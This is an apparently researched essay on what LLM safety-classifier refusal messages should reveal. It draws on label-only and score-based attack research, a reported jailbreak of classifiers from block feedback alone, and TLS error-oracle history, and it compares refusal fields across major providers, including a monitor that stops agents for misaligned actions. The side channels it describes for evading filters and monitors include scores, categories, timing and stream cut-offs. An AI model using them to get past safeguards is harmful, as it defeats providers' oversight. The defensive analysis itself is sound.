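In *Classifier Evasion*, the same group (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues) listed an open problem that matters for error messages: what feedback an attacker might get beyond a yes-or-no label, and how it would change the number of queries needed. Their one answer was that if a linear filter returns its score instead of its decision, D + 1 queries reveal the entire filter. For 1,000 features that is 1,001 queries, about an eighteenth of the 18,016 above. They did not discuss category labels.

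### Scores against labels on image classifiers

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues later measured the difference on a neural network that recognises images, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They changed each picture very slightly to try to make the network give it a particular wrong label. They ran the test with three kinds of feedback, using 1,000 pictures for each of the first two and 100 for the last.

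| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries | Price at $2.40 per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label with its probability | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label with its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Ilyas and colleagues quote this price for a commercial detector of indecent images, and it is applied to their results here as an illustration. Removing the last probability, which left the attacker with only the label, multiplied the median number of queries by 54, to 234 times the number needed with full scores.

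A slight change to a picture rarely changes the label, so most replies repeat the previous one and the attacker learns almost nothing from them. A count of the maximum bits would not show this, because the classifier chooses among 1,000 labels and a label could in principle carry almost 10 bits. The probability moves a little with nearly every change to the picture, so the attacker can learn something from nearly every reply. A severity rating on allowed requests helps an attacker for the same reason.

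The factor of 234 should not be applied to text filters. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so changing a single word may shift a classifier's score sharply. The attacker also needed one particular wrong label out of hundreds, which is harder than getting a filter to pass a text.

### What later work changed

Attacks that use only the label soon needed far fewer queries. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the first prominent one, in 2018, needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and its successors needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, cites one that needs 500 or fewer. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, the attack that used the fewest queries needed a median of 328.

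The 328 queries are not directly comparable with the 2.7 million reported by Ilyas and colleagues, because the later attacks accept any wrong label, which is easier than producing a specific one. Getting past a filter more closely resembles the easier task, so query counts in the hundreds are a better guide than counts in the millions for judging error messages.

Attacks that use only labels now need fewer queries, but so do attacks that use scores, so scores may still help an attacker. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* and noted that the number of queries needed had fallen quickly across the field.

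They also compared 30 attacks that an attacker prepares on a substitute classifier and then tries on the real one. The preparation needs no queries to the target, so the wording of the target's replies can't affect it. Similarly, if a service uses a downloadable classifier such as HaloGuard 2.0 and an attacker knows which one it is, they can run a copy and read every score themselves, so leaving the score out of the reply protects very little.

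The other change was to treat flagged queries as worse for the attacker than unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the classifier flagged half or more of the queries in every existing attack they tested. The attack with a median of 328 queries had 244 of them flagged. The researchers then redesigned several attacks and cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One redesigned attack reduced flags by a factor of less than 2 but needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries, which would be worthwhile only if a flagged query hurt the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

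*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even the improved attacks in this work cause a few hundred flags, enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) in effect replies that unflagged queries also matter, because the attacks that cause fewer flags can send millions of them for every hundred flags. The two criticisms suggest that a label-only attacker's main difficulty is getting caught or running out of money, and that getting caught is a risk only if the provider is watching.

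### Is it pointless to hide the category?

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that they had defeated leading safety classifiers using only feedback on whether each attempt was blocked. The classifiers included Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier (Davies, Giglemiani et al., *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*).

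One reading is that providers may as well name the category. If a capable attacker can already succeed with a generic message, withholding a category the attacker could have guessed protects nobody and hurts honest developers. The entropy calculation supports this for an attacker who keeps to one subject, because the label adds almost no information after the first few blocked requests.

But an attack that works can still require many queries. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time with every kind of feedback, though the number of queries it needed varied by a factor of 234. So although the one-bit result shows that a generic message doesn't make a filter safe, it doesn't show that further detail is harmless. Davies and colleagues report that preparing their attack triggered many flags, and they recommend monitoring across many requests. Any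 detail that reduced the number of flags would make that monitoring less effective.

The view that every extra detail makes an attack easier is well supported for confidence scores. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, recommends rounding confidence values or removing them unless users need them. It adds that attackers can still estimate a hidden score by sending similar inputs and watching for changes in the result, and that the benefit of hiding scores should be tested rather than assumed.

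There is much less evidence about how category labels help an attacker. None of the experiments described here compared attackers who saw a category label with attackers who saw only block or pass. Ilyas and colleagues came closest, since they designed their label-only attack to use a ranked list of several labels when available. But their published comparison used only the top label, so it doesn't show how much the extra labels helped.

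Without such a measurement, the case for withholding the category rests on particular situations. The label could help a novice who doesn't know that a service has a separate biology detector, someone whose request touches several forbidden subjects, or someone whose rewording moved the block from one detector to another. An expert working on a single subject would gain little. The category probably matters far less than a score in most attacks, but that is an inference from how the two kinds of feedback work, and a provider protecting against biological weapons may reasonably want better evidence.

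A provider could get some data by giving two groups of its own testers the same classifier and the same number of requests, showing the category to only one group, and counting successes, total requests and blocks. The test should include novices as well as experts, and services with several detectors as well as one, since the label could matter under those conditions.

The provider can make an easier first estimate from server records by taking accounts it has already banned for probing and checking how often each block had the same category as the one before. If the category repeated 98% of the time and there was only one alternative, the label carried about 0.14 bits per block, or 0.07 bits per request if half of requests were blocked. If the category kept changing, the label gave those senders considerably more information, and the provider should look at what they did next.

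## Checking what a generic message still gives away

A provider that doesn't name the category may still reveal it through another part of the reply. If biology and hacking blocks had the same text but different error codes, users could tell the categories apart by the codes. Security engineers dealt with this problem decades before language models, and they also devised the generic error message.

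The best-known example is the login page. *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a program that replies either "unknown username" or "incorrect password". An attacker can try names until the password message appears, and then has a valid username, which is half of what they need to log in. MITRE's fix is to reply "incorrect username or password" in both cases.

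A generic login error can inconvenience honest users. Someone who has mistyped their username may reset a password that was correct. The inconvenience is small because a login has only two fields to check, whereas a blocked prompt may contain thousands of words.

### Two kinds of error

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that the difference between two errors could expose an encrypted message. Secure web servers then used a protocol called SSL, in which the browser encrypted a secret and the server decrypted it. The server checked that the result had the prescribed format, beginning with two fixed bytes.

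An eavesdropper who had recorded someone's encrypted secret could send the server altered copies of it. Nearly all of them failed, either because the decrypted copy had the wrong format or because it had the right format but failed a later check. Which failure occurred depended on the secret, so a server that reported the two differently revealed a little about the secret each time.

Each alteration multiplied the hidden number by a value the eavesdropper had chosen, so a copy with the right format limited the number to certain ranges. In the last stage of the attack, each such copy cut the remaining range roughly in half. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million altered copies would typically be enough. In tests, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million.

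Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for vulnerability to Bleichenbacher's attack. One checked only the message's format. Another also checked its length and version number but sent different alerts for different failures, so the attack still worked. Only the third checked all three without leaking information through its alerts.

Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described a similar flaw in the way many protocols encrypted ordinary traffic. These protocols split a message into blocks and filled out the last block with padding. They could also add an authentication code, which shows whether anyone has altered the message. TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL, had one error for bad padding and another for a wrong code. An attacker who could tell the two errors apart and keep trying could decrypt an eight-byte block with 1,024 altered messages on average, or 128 per byte.

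Vaudenay nevertheless considered the attack less practical against TLS, because a padding error ended the session and the attacker could not simply try again. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent the same error as an unencrypted warning and usually let the session continue. The penalty for a failed attempt mattered as much as the wording of the error. The same is true for someone who probes a safety classifier and may lose their account.

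### Timing differences survived the new wording

The obvious fix was to send the same message for both errors. SSL 3.0 already did this, but Vaudenay thought it debatable whether that stopped anyone from telling them apart. A server could reject a message with bad padding at once, but took slightly longer when the padding was good because it then computed the authentication code. Bleichenbacher had described a timing leak of this kind in 1998.

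OpenSSL (2003), a widely used encryption library, began computing the authentication code even after finding bad padding. The TLS 1.2 standard recommended the same thing, as *Attack of the week* (2013) recounts. This didn't fully work, because the server could not know how much of a badly padded message to include in the computation, and that amount affected how long the computation took. The standard's writers knew that "a small timing channel" remained but believed it was too small to exploit.

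In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson exploited this timing difference in an attack they named Lucky Thirteen. The difference was a few hundred processor cycles, well under a millionth of a second. Random variation in network speed hid it in any single reply, so the attacker had to average many replies. In its simplest form, the attack needed about 8 million sessions to recover one block, with the attacker on the same local network as the server. AlFardan and Paterson rejected random delays as a defence because an attacker can average those out too.

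A rough formula shows why. Suppose one kind of reply is slower by δ on average, and random variation in the timings has standard deviation σ. For the gap between the two averages to reach twice its standard error, an observer needs about

n = 8(σ/δ)²

replies of each kind. Halving the difference quadruples the work, and so does doubling the noise, but neither makes the measurement impossible. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* reached the same conclusion in 2023, after its tests found timing leaks in many encryption libraries that people had thought immune to Bleichenbacher's attack. One of the leaks, in a library called GnuTLS, came from code that decided which error message to print if debugging was switched on.

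The designers of TLS eventually gave up on patching. TLS 1.3 removed both of the vulnerable methods.

### The rules on error messages

Guidance on error messages now covers both wording and timing. MITRE's *CWE-209*, on messages that contain sensitive information, recommends "minimal details that are useful to the intended audience and no one else". It warns against messages that are too cryptic or too detailed. It also recommends putting further details in logs and keeping the methods used to determine the error out of the message, because attackers can use such information to refine their attempts.

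CWE-204 repeats this advice for replies whose differences reveal something about a program's internal state. MITRE's CWE-208 covers differences in timing, such as those in the responses of a router that stopped checking a password at the first wrong character. It offers fixes for particular examples but no general remedy, which is unsurprising given the history of TLS. MITRE files both under CWE-203, a broader weakness that covers any observable difference of this sort.

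The American standards agency NIST covers error messages in control SI-11 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-11 Error Handling*, requires error messages to tell people what they need to correct a problem while leaving out anything an attacker could use. It also requires organisations to decide which people or roles may see the messages.

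None of these texts requires a generic message in every case. CWE-209's warning about revealing methods is a reason not to name the classifier that blocked an LLM request, and a stronger reason not to return its score. It is a weaker reason to withhold the category, which describes what the classifier concluded and not how it reached that conclusion. SI-11 supports naming the category when a developer needs it to fix a problem, unless attackers could exploit that information. Its second requirement also allows a service to tell the developer more than the end user.

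But the examples in these texts are things like file paths, database queries and passwords. An attacker can clearly exploit a leaked password, while how useful a category label would be is uncertain and depends on how much the attacker already knows. Citing CWE-209 doesn't settle that question.

### What has to look the same

The login page shows that the login failed but hides which check failed. A generic message for blocked requests can likewise hide only which check blocked the request, since the user can see that there is no answer. The aim is therefore to make all classifier blocks look alike, whichever detector acted and at whatever stage. Some providers may also want blocks to look like the model's own refusals, which is harder because the model writes new wording for each refusal.

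Hackett and Garraghan reported in *Behind the Refusal* (July 2026) that outsiders could recognise hidden filters and the categories they were designed to block. A provider that uses a generic message should therefore test whether its own staff can sort blocked replies by category without access to the server's records. If they can, the generic message hides the category from honest developers but not from determined attackers.

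The test matters less for details the provider already discloses. A service that names the category doesn't need to keep response times from revealing it, but should still check that they don't track the classifier's score.

| Part of the reply | What differences can reveal | What uniformity costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | Whether a classifier, the model or a malformed request caused the failure | Their software can't tell whether to retry, reword or report a bug |
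| Headers (technical data sent with a reply) | Which internal system handled the request | Almost nothing, if the request ID remains |
| Wording | The detector or category | They lose the quickest clue to the right repair |
| Token counts | Whether the model had started to answer, and how far it got | They can't check their usage |
| Charges | Whether the model ran before the block | They may pay for answers they never received |
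| Time to first token | Which checks the request went through | They wait longer |
| A stream that stops midway | Roughly which part of the answer triggered the classifier | They see no text until the checks have finished |

### Codes, wording and charges

Headers are the easiest to fix. MITRE lists a product that unintentionally revealed which network ports it was filtering because a counter in its replies had an unusual value. A provider can remove internal names and counters from its replies without inconveniencing anyone. It should keep the request ID but generate it at random, so it doesn't indicate which classifier acted.

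A provider can make status codes too uniform. All classifier blocks can share one code, but a malformed request or a restricted account should have a different one. OpenAI's all-purpose "invalid prompt" error left developers unable to tell a blocked request from a restricted account. With separate codes, a banned attacker learns that the account is the problem, but they would soon have noticed that every request was failing.

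Standardising the wording is just as easy, but it hurts honest developers more because a generic message omits the category they need for most fixes. The provider should also use the same layout for every refusal. If only some detectors fill in an optional field, its presence reveals that one of them triggered the refusal, even when the text is always the same.

Token counts and charges are harder to hide without giving false figures. A service may count no output tokens when it blocks a prompt and 200 when it blocks an answer, so the count shows at which stage the classifier acted. Reporting the same made-up number each time would conceal this, but developers could no longer reconcile the count with their bills.

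A provider could instead report and charge for only the input tokens of every blocked request. The developer already knows roughly how long the prompt was, so the number reveals little. But a developer who repeatedly halves a long document to find one offending paragraph would pay for every failed attempt. Charging nothing for any blocked request would also treat all blocks alike, and it would be fairer to people the classifier blocked by mistake. But it would make blocked attempts free for attackers, and the provider would have to cover the cost of answers its output classifier stopped.

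### Time and broken streams

Timing differences in LLM services can be much larger than those in encryption. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured a security tool that checked each prompt and each answer with separate calls to a language model. When the input check blocked a request, the reply came back in about half a second. Requests that passed every check took 10 to 15 seconds, because the input check, the main model and the output check ran one after another. In such a system, a block from the output check comes only after the main model has run, so a user can tell it from an input block by the delay alone.

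The service could delay every input block until an output block might plausibly have arrived. Only blocked requests would be slower, so most users wouldn't notice. But a developer looking for the cause of a wrong block would wait about two minutes instead of five seconds for ten blocked attempts in a row. That delay is still small compared with the days some developers have spent on errors they couldn't interpret. Automated agents that run into many blocks would also slow down.

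Timing differences between allowed requests are harder to hide. OpenAI's system for biology uses a fast classifier to decide whether a slower one should examine the content. If the slower check noticeably delays some answers, the delay reveals that the fast classifier labeled those requests as biology, even though they passed. This signal resembles a coarse severity rating for allowed requests, and an attacker can collect it without triggering a block.

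To remove the difference, the provider would have to delay the other answers as well. One extra second on each of a million daily requests adds about 278 hours of waiting per day. The provider could avoid the delay by running the slower check while the main model starts on its answer, as long as the check finishes before the first token is due. That requires more computing power and wastes some of the model's work whenever a request fails the check.

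Random delays are easier to add but give limited protection. Suppose a service tries to hide a 0.1-second difference behind a uniform random delay of up to one second. The delay's standard deviation is about 0.29 seconds, so by the formula above an observer needs about 67 replies of each kind to see the difference. Honest users wait an extra half-second on average. An attacker comparing two kinds of block would need well over 100 blocks, which a provider may notice, so random delays help more here than they did in TLS. They do little to hide a difference between allowed requests, because an attacker can send many of those without raising an alarm.

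When a stream stops midway, the last words to arrive also give a clue to what triggered the output classifier. The clue is less precise than matched text, the top rung of the ladder, because the classifier judges everything written so far. It can help an honest developer for the same reason it helps an attacker. Following Anthropic's instruction to discard the fragment removes it from the screen, but an attacker can keep it.

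The only complete remedy is to hold back the whole answer until the output classifier has checked it. Every user then has to wait for the full answer to be written, instead of starting to read after about a second. A short buffer is a compromise. If the service releases each token only after the classifier has read the next 50, the reader starts slightly later, and the visible text ends well before the passage that caused the block. The reader can still see that the answer was under way when it stopped.

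OpenAI sometimes holds back the stream only for users it suspects of breaking its rules. Other users don't have to wait, but a user whose answers suddenly stop streaming may conclude that OpenAI suspects them, though an honest user would probably blame a slow connection.

### Disguising a block as an ordinary answer

A provider could go further and try to hide the block itself, which is rung 0 on the ladder. The user would get a vague answer, an answer from a weaker model or even a deliberately false one, with no sign that a classifier had acted.

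Encryption offers a precedent. To defeat Bleichenbacher's attack, the TLS standards had servers treat a badly formatted message as if it were correct. The server continued with a random secret, so the connection failed later, as it would for a well-formed message whose content the sender didn't know. Even this fairly simple measure was hard to implement correctly. Red Hat notes that in 2018 researchers found many internet servers still vulnerable to slight variations of the original attack.

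The deception in TLS hurt almost nobody, because a working browser doesn't send badly formatted messages. But honest people do trigger safety classifiers. In the hypothetical service with a million requests a day, disguised blocks would deceive about ten honest users for every user who had broken the policy.

Disguising a refusal as an ordinary answer could still make attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute defeated leading classifiers knowing only whether each attempt was blocked, and a convincing disguise would make that information unreliable. It might work best against novices, who would know to try again after an open refusal but could accept a useless answer about a dangerous subject and stop.

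Experts are harder to fool because they can judge whether an answer is good. The disguise also has to work for every row of the checklist. Vaudenay made a similar point about IPsec, another encryption protocol, where the receiver silently discarded a message with bad padding and logged it. An attacker might still learn something from the receiver's silence, or from what the person reading the log did next. None of the work described here measured how long a disguised block would deceive a determined attacker, so we can only guess at the benefit.

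The drawbacks are easier to see. Suppose the teacher asks which household cleaners pupils should never mix, and the classifier wrongly blocks the question. If the model openly refuses, the teacher can look in a textbook. If it gives a vague answer that leaves out bleach and ammonia, the answer looks complete, and the teacher may pass it on to a class. The ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected suggest that users would even prefer the vague answer to an open refusal, so they would have less reason to look elsewhere.

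Disguised blocks also leave developers looking for faults in their own software, as some Codex users did after OpenAI switched them to a weaker model without telling them. Disguised blocks would corrupt measurements too, because testers such as Eisner could no longer tell blocked attempts from wrong answers.

Announcing the practice in advance would be more honest, but it wouldn't tell anyone which answers to distrust. A toxicologist who knew that a service sometimes gave false answers about poisons could not safely use any of its answers about poisons.

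Making a block look like the model's own refusal is a milder deception, because the user at least knows that the request failed and can go elsewhere. The developer may still waste time changing unrelated filter settings, or editing the model's instructions when a classifier was responsible. A plain generic message avoids that deception and still withholds the category and the score.

A system can also openly pass the request to a less capable model. The user gets an answer, and a notice naming the model lets the developer account for any loss of quality. An attacker can learn from the notice that the request triggered a filter, which a disguised switch would have hidden, but honest users also learn that the filter affected the answer they are relying on.

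## Comparing what current services return

The main providers differ in how much detail they return about a refusal, and most also vary it within their own services. OpenAI, for example, returns numerical scores from one filter and almost nothing from another. The responses also change every few months, so code written for last year's errors may not recognize the current ones.

### Anthropic adds a category

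In 2025, when a classifier stopped a Claude request, the developer received `stop_reason: "refusal"` and any text the model had already written, but not the name of the classifier or the category. Anthropic warned that "No additional refusal message is included," so developers had to write their own message for end users. They also had to remove or change the refused turn, or later requests in the same conversation would fail too.

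On 28 May 2026, Anthropic began documenting another field, `stop_details`, which contains a category and a short explanation. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say applications could use it to "route different classes of refusal to the right next step". The entry addresses what developers need and doesn't discuss attackers. The category could at first be `cyber`, `bio` or null, and Anthropic has since added three more categories.

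| Category | What the request could involve | In the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or other tools for attacking computers | From 28 May 2026 |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | From 28 May 2026 |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to print its internal reasoning | From 9 June 2026 |
| `frontier_llm` | Building AI models that compete with Anthropic's | By 24 September 2026 |
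| `general_harms` | Any other area of the usage policy | By November 2026 |

`reasoning_extraction` and `frontier_llm` enforce Anthropic's commercial terms, so a block in either category doesn't mean the request was dangerous. An innocent prompt can easily trigger `reasoning_extraction`. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes. It tells developers to check their system prompts and tool descriptions for this wording and to ask for a short explanation of the answer instead, but a developer who saw only "refusal" would have no reason to look there.

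The explanation adds little to the category. Anthropic's sample explanation for `cyber` reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." It doesn't identify which words triggered the refusal, and the reply contains no score or severity, so Anthropic is now on rung 3.

The category is still null for blocks that fit none of the named areas. Anthropic describes null as "a normal, permanent value" in these cases, and the explanation is null as well. These blocks remain on rung 2. Because the category can be null, programs should detect a block from `stop_reason` and treat the category as optional.

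In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic also announced a plan to use the same marker for all refusals, including the model's own. The November 2026 version still describes the marker as the sign of a classifier block. If Anthropic carried out the plan without adding another field, developers would have a simpler check but could no longer tell whether the classifier or the model had declined.

### The category chooses the next model

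On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced automatic retries on another model. On 24 July, it added a default mode in which the category determines which model gets the request next.

The developer turns on automatic fallback by adding `fallbacks: "default"` to a request. If a classifier blocks the request, the API runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. The developer receives a single reply that includes the name of the model that answered and a record of the switch, such as `"trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}`.

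For some categories, Anthropic recommends no other model, so the developer just gets the refusal. `reasoning_extraction` is one of them, since the remedy is to change the prompt. If the recommended model is too busy, the developer gets the refusal and the name of a model to try directly. Developers can instead list up to three models of their own, which the API tries in order.

Only a classifier block triggers the switch. If the original model is overloaded or the server fails, the developer gets that error unchanged. Developers can therefore count each switch as a block.

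After switching a conversation to a replacement model, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. The replies to those requests contain no record of a switch because no model declined the requests. A developer who counts only switches will therefore underestimate how many answers came from the replacement model, although every reply includes the model's name.

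This design discloses the category even when the end user gets a complete answer. If blocked biology requests went to one model and blocked hacking requests to another, the name of the model that answered would reveal the category even without a category field. Anthropic doesn't publish the routing for each model, but a user could work out much of it from a few dozen replies. To keep the category secret, a provider would have to send every blocked request to the same model or hide the model's name. Hiding the name has already caused a lot of confusion among users of OpenAI's Codex.

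### OpenAI returns different errors for different filters

The oldest relevant error from OpenAI was returned when it blocked the prompt "Hello" in August 2025. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* gives the full reply, which has the `type` `invalid_request_error` and the `code` `invalid_prompt`. Both values could also describe a malformed request, and only the accompanying message mentions the usage policy. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists more precise error codes for images, with separate ones for an invalid format, an image that is too large and an image that violates the content policy.

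OpenAI still used `invalid_prompt` a year later, and a fault at the company could cause the error. On 29 July 2026 it reported *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* and fixed the problem 85 minutes after its first notice. Developers who got the error during the incident might have rewritten prompts that had nothing wrong with them.

The text of an error message sometimes reveals more than the error code. In *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, Alex asked Microsoft's support forum about two messages that began "Invalid prompt". Alex labelled one a violation of the rules on "chain-of-thought distillation", which means training another model on a model's written reasoning. That message contained the usual advice to try a different prompt. The other, which Alex labelled "biosecurity", said that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons. Someone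 who had seen both messages could tell the two kinds of block apart, but a program that looked only for "Invalid prompt" could not.

Alex's company hadn't changed its prompts recently and wanted to know which one had broken the rules. Anthropic blocks similar requests under the label `reasoning_extraction`. With that label, Alex would at least have known to look for instructions about showing the model's reasoning.

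For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI uses a code that contains the policy area, `cyber_policy`. This is rung 3, but the code can have two meanings. Most customers receive it after OpenAI suspends their access to the model because of suspicious activity. For customers with an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data, OpenAI also returns the code when it blocks an individual request. Those customers can't tell from the code alone whether to change the request or ask for their access back.

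The notices in OpenAI's own products seem to have become less specific. In June 2026, OpenAI listed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and a matching notice for biology as older wording that some models or app versions might still show. The newer notice, "This content can't be shown", omits both the subject that raised concern and the fact that flags had built up over time. OpenAI didn't explain the change. By the end of July, it had removed the list of notices from the page and wrote only that the product "may not return the content".

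But the short notice sometimes came with more detail. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* (July 2026), csernab quoted a message that began with "This content can't be shown" and added that OpenAI was especially careful with biological research and that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. A user who got this version learned the category and where to apply for an exception. This message was on rung 3, although the help page alone would suggest that OpenAI had moved to rung 1.

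OpenAI has also become more open about changing models since Codex silently switched them in February. The June help page describes a notice that appears during an extra check and lets the user choose to retry the request with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models through this control.

A newer filter checks the model's conduct instead of the user's request. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced it on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, a model that can work through long tasks as an agent. If OpenAI stops a task before the answer starts, the developer gets the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to stop sending actions for that conversation and not to retry automatically. But after a classifier block, Anthropic tells developers to send the request to another model. If both cases returned the same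 vague error, developers wouldn't know which instruction to follow.

The developer can look up a separate alert about the stopped task. OpenAI's sample alert includes the type `potentially_unintended_data_access` and a plain-language reason. OpenAI calls the reason "customer-safe" and derives it from the type, so it restates the category as a sentence, like Anthropic's explanation. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain get null instead. Another field, `request_paused`, shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but a value of true doesn't confirm that the model stopped.

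### The scores that OpenAI does return

Since 4 June 2026, OpenAI has let developers add a `moderation` setting to a request and receive scores for both the prompt and the answer. The classifier covers 13 categories and subcategories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each. In OpenAI's sample, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

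This is rung 5, but the classifier doesn't block anything. The model answers normally, and the developer decides what to do with the classifier's result. OpenAI warns against acting on a score automatically, partly because the classifier can flag a model's refusal just for discussing the harmful subject. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so developers may need to adjust their thresholds. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the last word, too late to keep users from seeing harmful text if each word is displayed as it arrives.

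The scores also reveal little about the filters that do block requests. None of the 13 categories is biology or cybersecurity, though `illicit` covers advice on committing illegal acts. In *Invalid Prompt error despite innocuous conversation logs*, a developer reported that an agent kept failing with `invalid_prompt` while reading the documentation for the company's own web application. OpenAI's moderation service raised no flag when the developer ran the conversation through it. An attacker would learn just as little about that block from the service.

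### Microsoft rates content that it allows

Microsoft's Azure attaches ratings to successful replies as well as blocked ones. In the sample from *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the model finishes its answer normally, and the reply still includes ratings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, such as `"violence": {"filtered": false, "severity": "safe"}`. Azure rates the prompt and the answer separately, so a developer in Pierre-Yves's position could compare the two sets of ratings to see whether the French chatbot's instructions or its reply had caused the problem.

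Microsoft's sample describes filters that block medium and high severities, so a rating of `low` on an allowed request is a warning. Developers can also turn off a filter's blocking and still receive its ratings, which lets them test a change on real traffic before enforcing it.

Azure's optional detectors return different fields. The one for prompt attacks returns `detected` and `filtered`, each true or false, so a developer can tell when it detected an attack but let the request through. If an answer contains code from a public repository, another detector can return the URL of an example repository and its licence. A third looks for statements that the source material doesn't support, and can return the start and end positions of the doubtful passage. Those positions are as useful as the matched text, and the person reading them is unlikely to be an attacker. Profanity lists and customer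 blocklists can also produce annotations.

Azure sometimes returns none of this. A customer in the forum thread *Content filters hitting with no explanation* had set the filters to annotate without blocking, but requests still failed, and the field for filter results was null. Someone replied that Azure also has a built-in safety layer that customers can't configure, that blocks from this layer leave the field empty, and that this "does appear to be a transparency gap".

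Forum replies are weak evidence about how Microsoft's systems work internally. Rota (2026) asked in *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors* about safe requests that Azure had blocked, and the answer cited a support site for Claude, an unlikely source of information about Microsoft's filters. In the other thread, the empty field is better evidence than the explanation of it, because the customer had seen the field.

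### Google returns a code word or a precise score

Google's *Safety and content filters*, an undated page about its Gemini models, shows that Google's fixed filters, which customers can't change, report a block differently from its configurable ones.

Google returns one of three codes for a blocked prompt. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually means child sexual abuse material, `BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` means that no reason is specified, and `OTHER` covers every remaining reason. Google notes beside `OTHER` that it doesn't support all languages, so a developer who gets this code may have a language problem rather than a safety one.

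The codes for blocked answers are more informative. `SPII` means a fixed filter found sensitive personal information, and `RECITATION` means the model may have been reciting existing material. Neither code comes with a score. Google also deletes the whole text of a blocked answer, whereas Anthropic may leave a fragment for the developer to discard.

Google returns the code `SAFETY` when one of its configurable filters is triggered, along with ratings for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each category gets a probability score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful, and a severity score, which estimates how bad the harm would be.

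Google's sample code tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks it for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter, on its strictest setting, blocks the answer, which scores 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity. The probability scores for the other three categories are below 0.0001, so a developer can see at once which filter to relax.

Google says it rounds these scores to one decimal place, but the scores in its samples have many more. The extra digits help someone studying the filter. In one sample, a severity of 0.285 has the grade "low", while the stubbed-toe answer is "medium" at 0.308. If both samples come from the same version of the filter, the boundary between the two grades must lie between those scores. Rounding would have turned both into 0.3 and hidden how close they were, though the grades would still differ.

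Developers may never see these scores, because Google's default setting for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models is `OFF`, which turns off both blocking and ratings. A restricted setting, `BLOCK_NONE`, turns off blocking but keeps the scores. Google's instructions for plain web requests still list a stricter default, so it is safer to choose a setting explicitly. The fixed filters stay on under every setting, so a developer who leaves everything at `OFF` will see only the blocks from those filters, which come with the least explanation.

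### Amazon's trace and the gateways in between

Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from several companies and lets customers add their own set of filters, called a guardrail. The customer writes the message shown after a block, so it can be as vague or specific as they like.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts the technical detail in a separate trace. Its *GuardrailTraceAssessment* has four optional fields, which hold the reason for the action, an assessment of the input, assessments of the output, and the model's output. Because the trace can include the model's output, an app that passes the whole trace to its users could show them text that the guardrail was supposed to stop.

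Many requests also pass through a gateway, a service that connects an app to several providers through one interface, and error details can be lost there. OpenRouter's *Error handling* explains that one of its interfaces uses a reduced set of codes, so several internal errors return the same code. For example, both `context_length_exceeded` and `invalid_request` become `invalid_prompt`. A developer who has read about OpenAI's policy blocks might see that code and start removing sensitive words from a prompt that was only too long. OpenRouter also documents a separate `error_type` field, which developers should check first.

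A company that runs its own gateway can deliberately limit who sees the details of a block. It can request a trace from Bedrock or annotations from Azure, pass the details to its own engineers, and remove them from replies to outside users. The gateway can't restore a category that the provider never sent. The company could run its own classifier, but that classifier's category would be a guess about why the provider blocked the request.

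### Customers get scores only from filters they control

The table compares the replies. "Provider" in the second column means the company running the service imposes the filter on its customers.

| Service and filter | Who controls it | What the reply contains | Rung | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier | Provider | `refusal` | 2 | 2025 |
| Anthropic, current | Provider | Category and explanation, or null | 3, or 2 if null | November 2026 |
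| OpenAI, `invalid_prompt` | Provider | Advice to try another prompt | 1 | August 2025, in use July 2026 |
| OpenAI, `cyber_policy` | Provider | Policy area in the error code | 3 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, notice in its apps | Provider | "This content can't be shown", sometimes with the subject | 1 or 3 | June and July 2026 |
| OpenAI, misalignment monitoring | Provider | Error code, with the type of problem in an alert | 3 | September 2026 |
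| OpenAI, moderation scores | Customer | Flag and score for 13 categories | 5 | June 2026 onwards |
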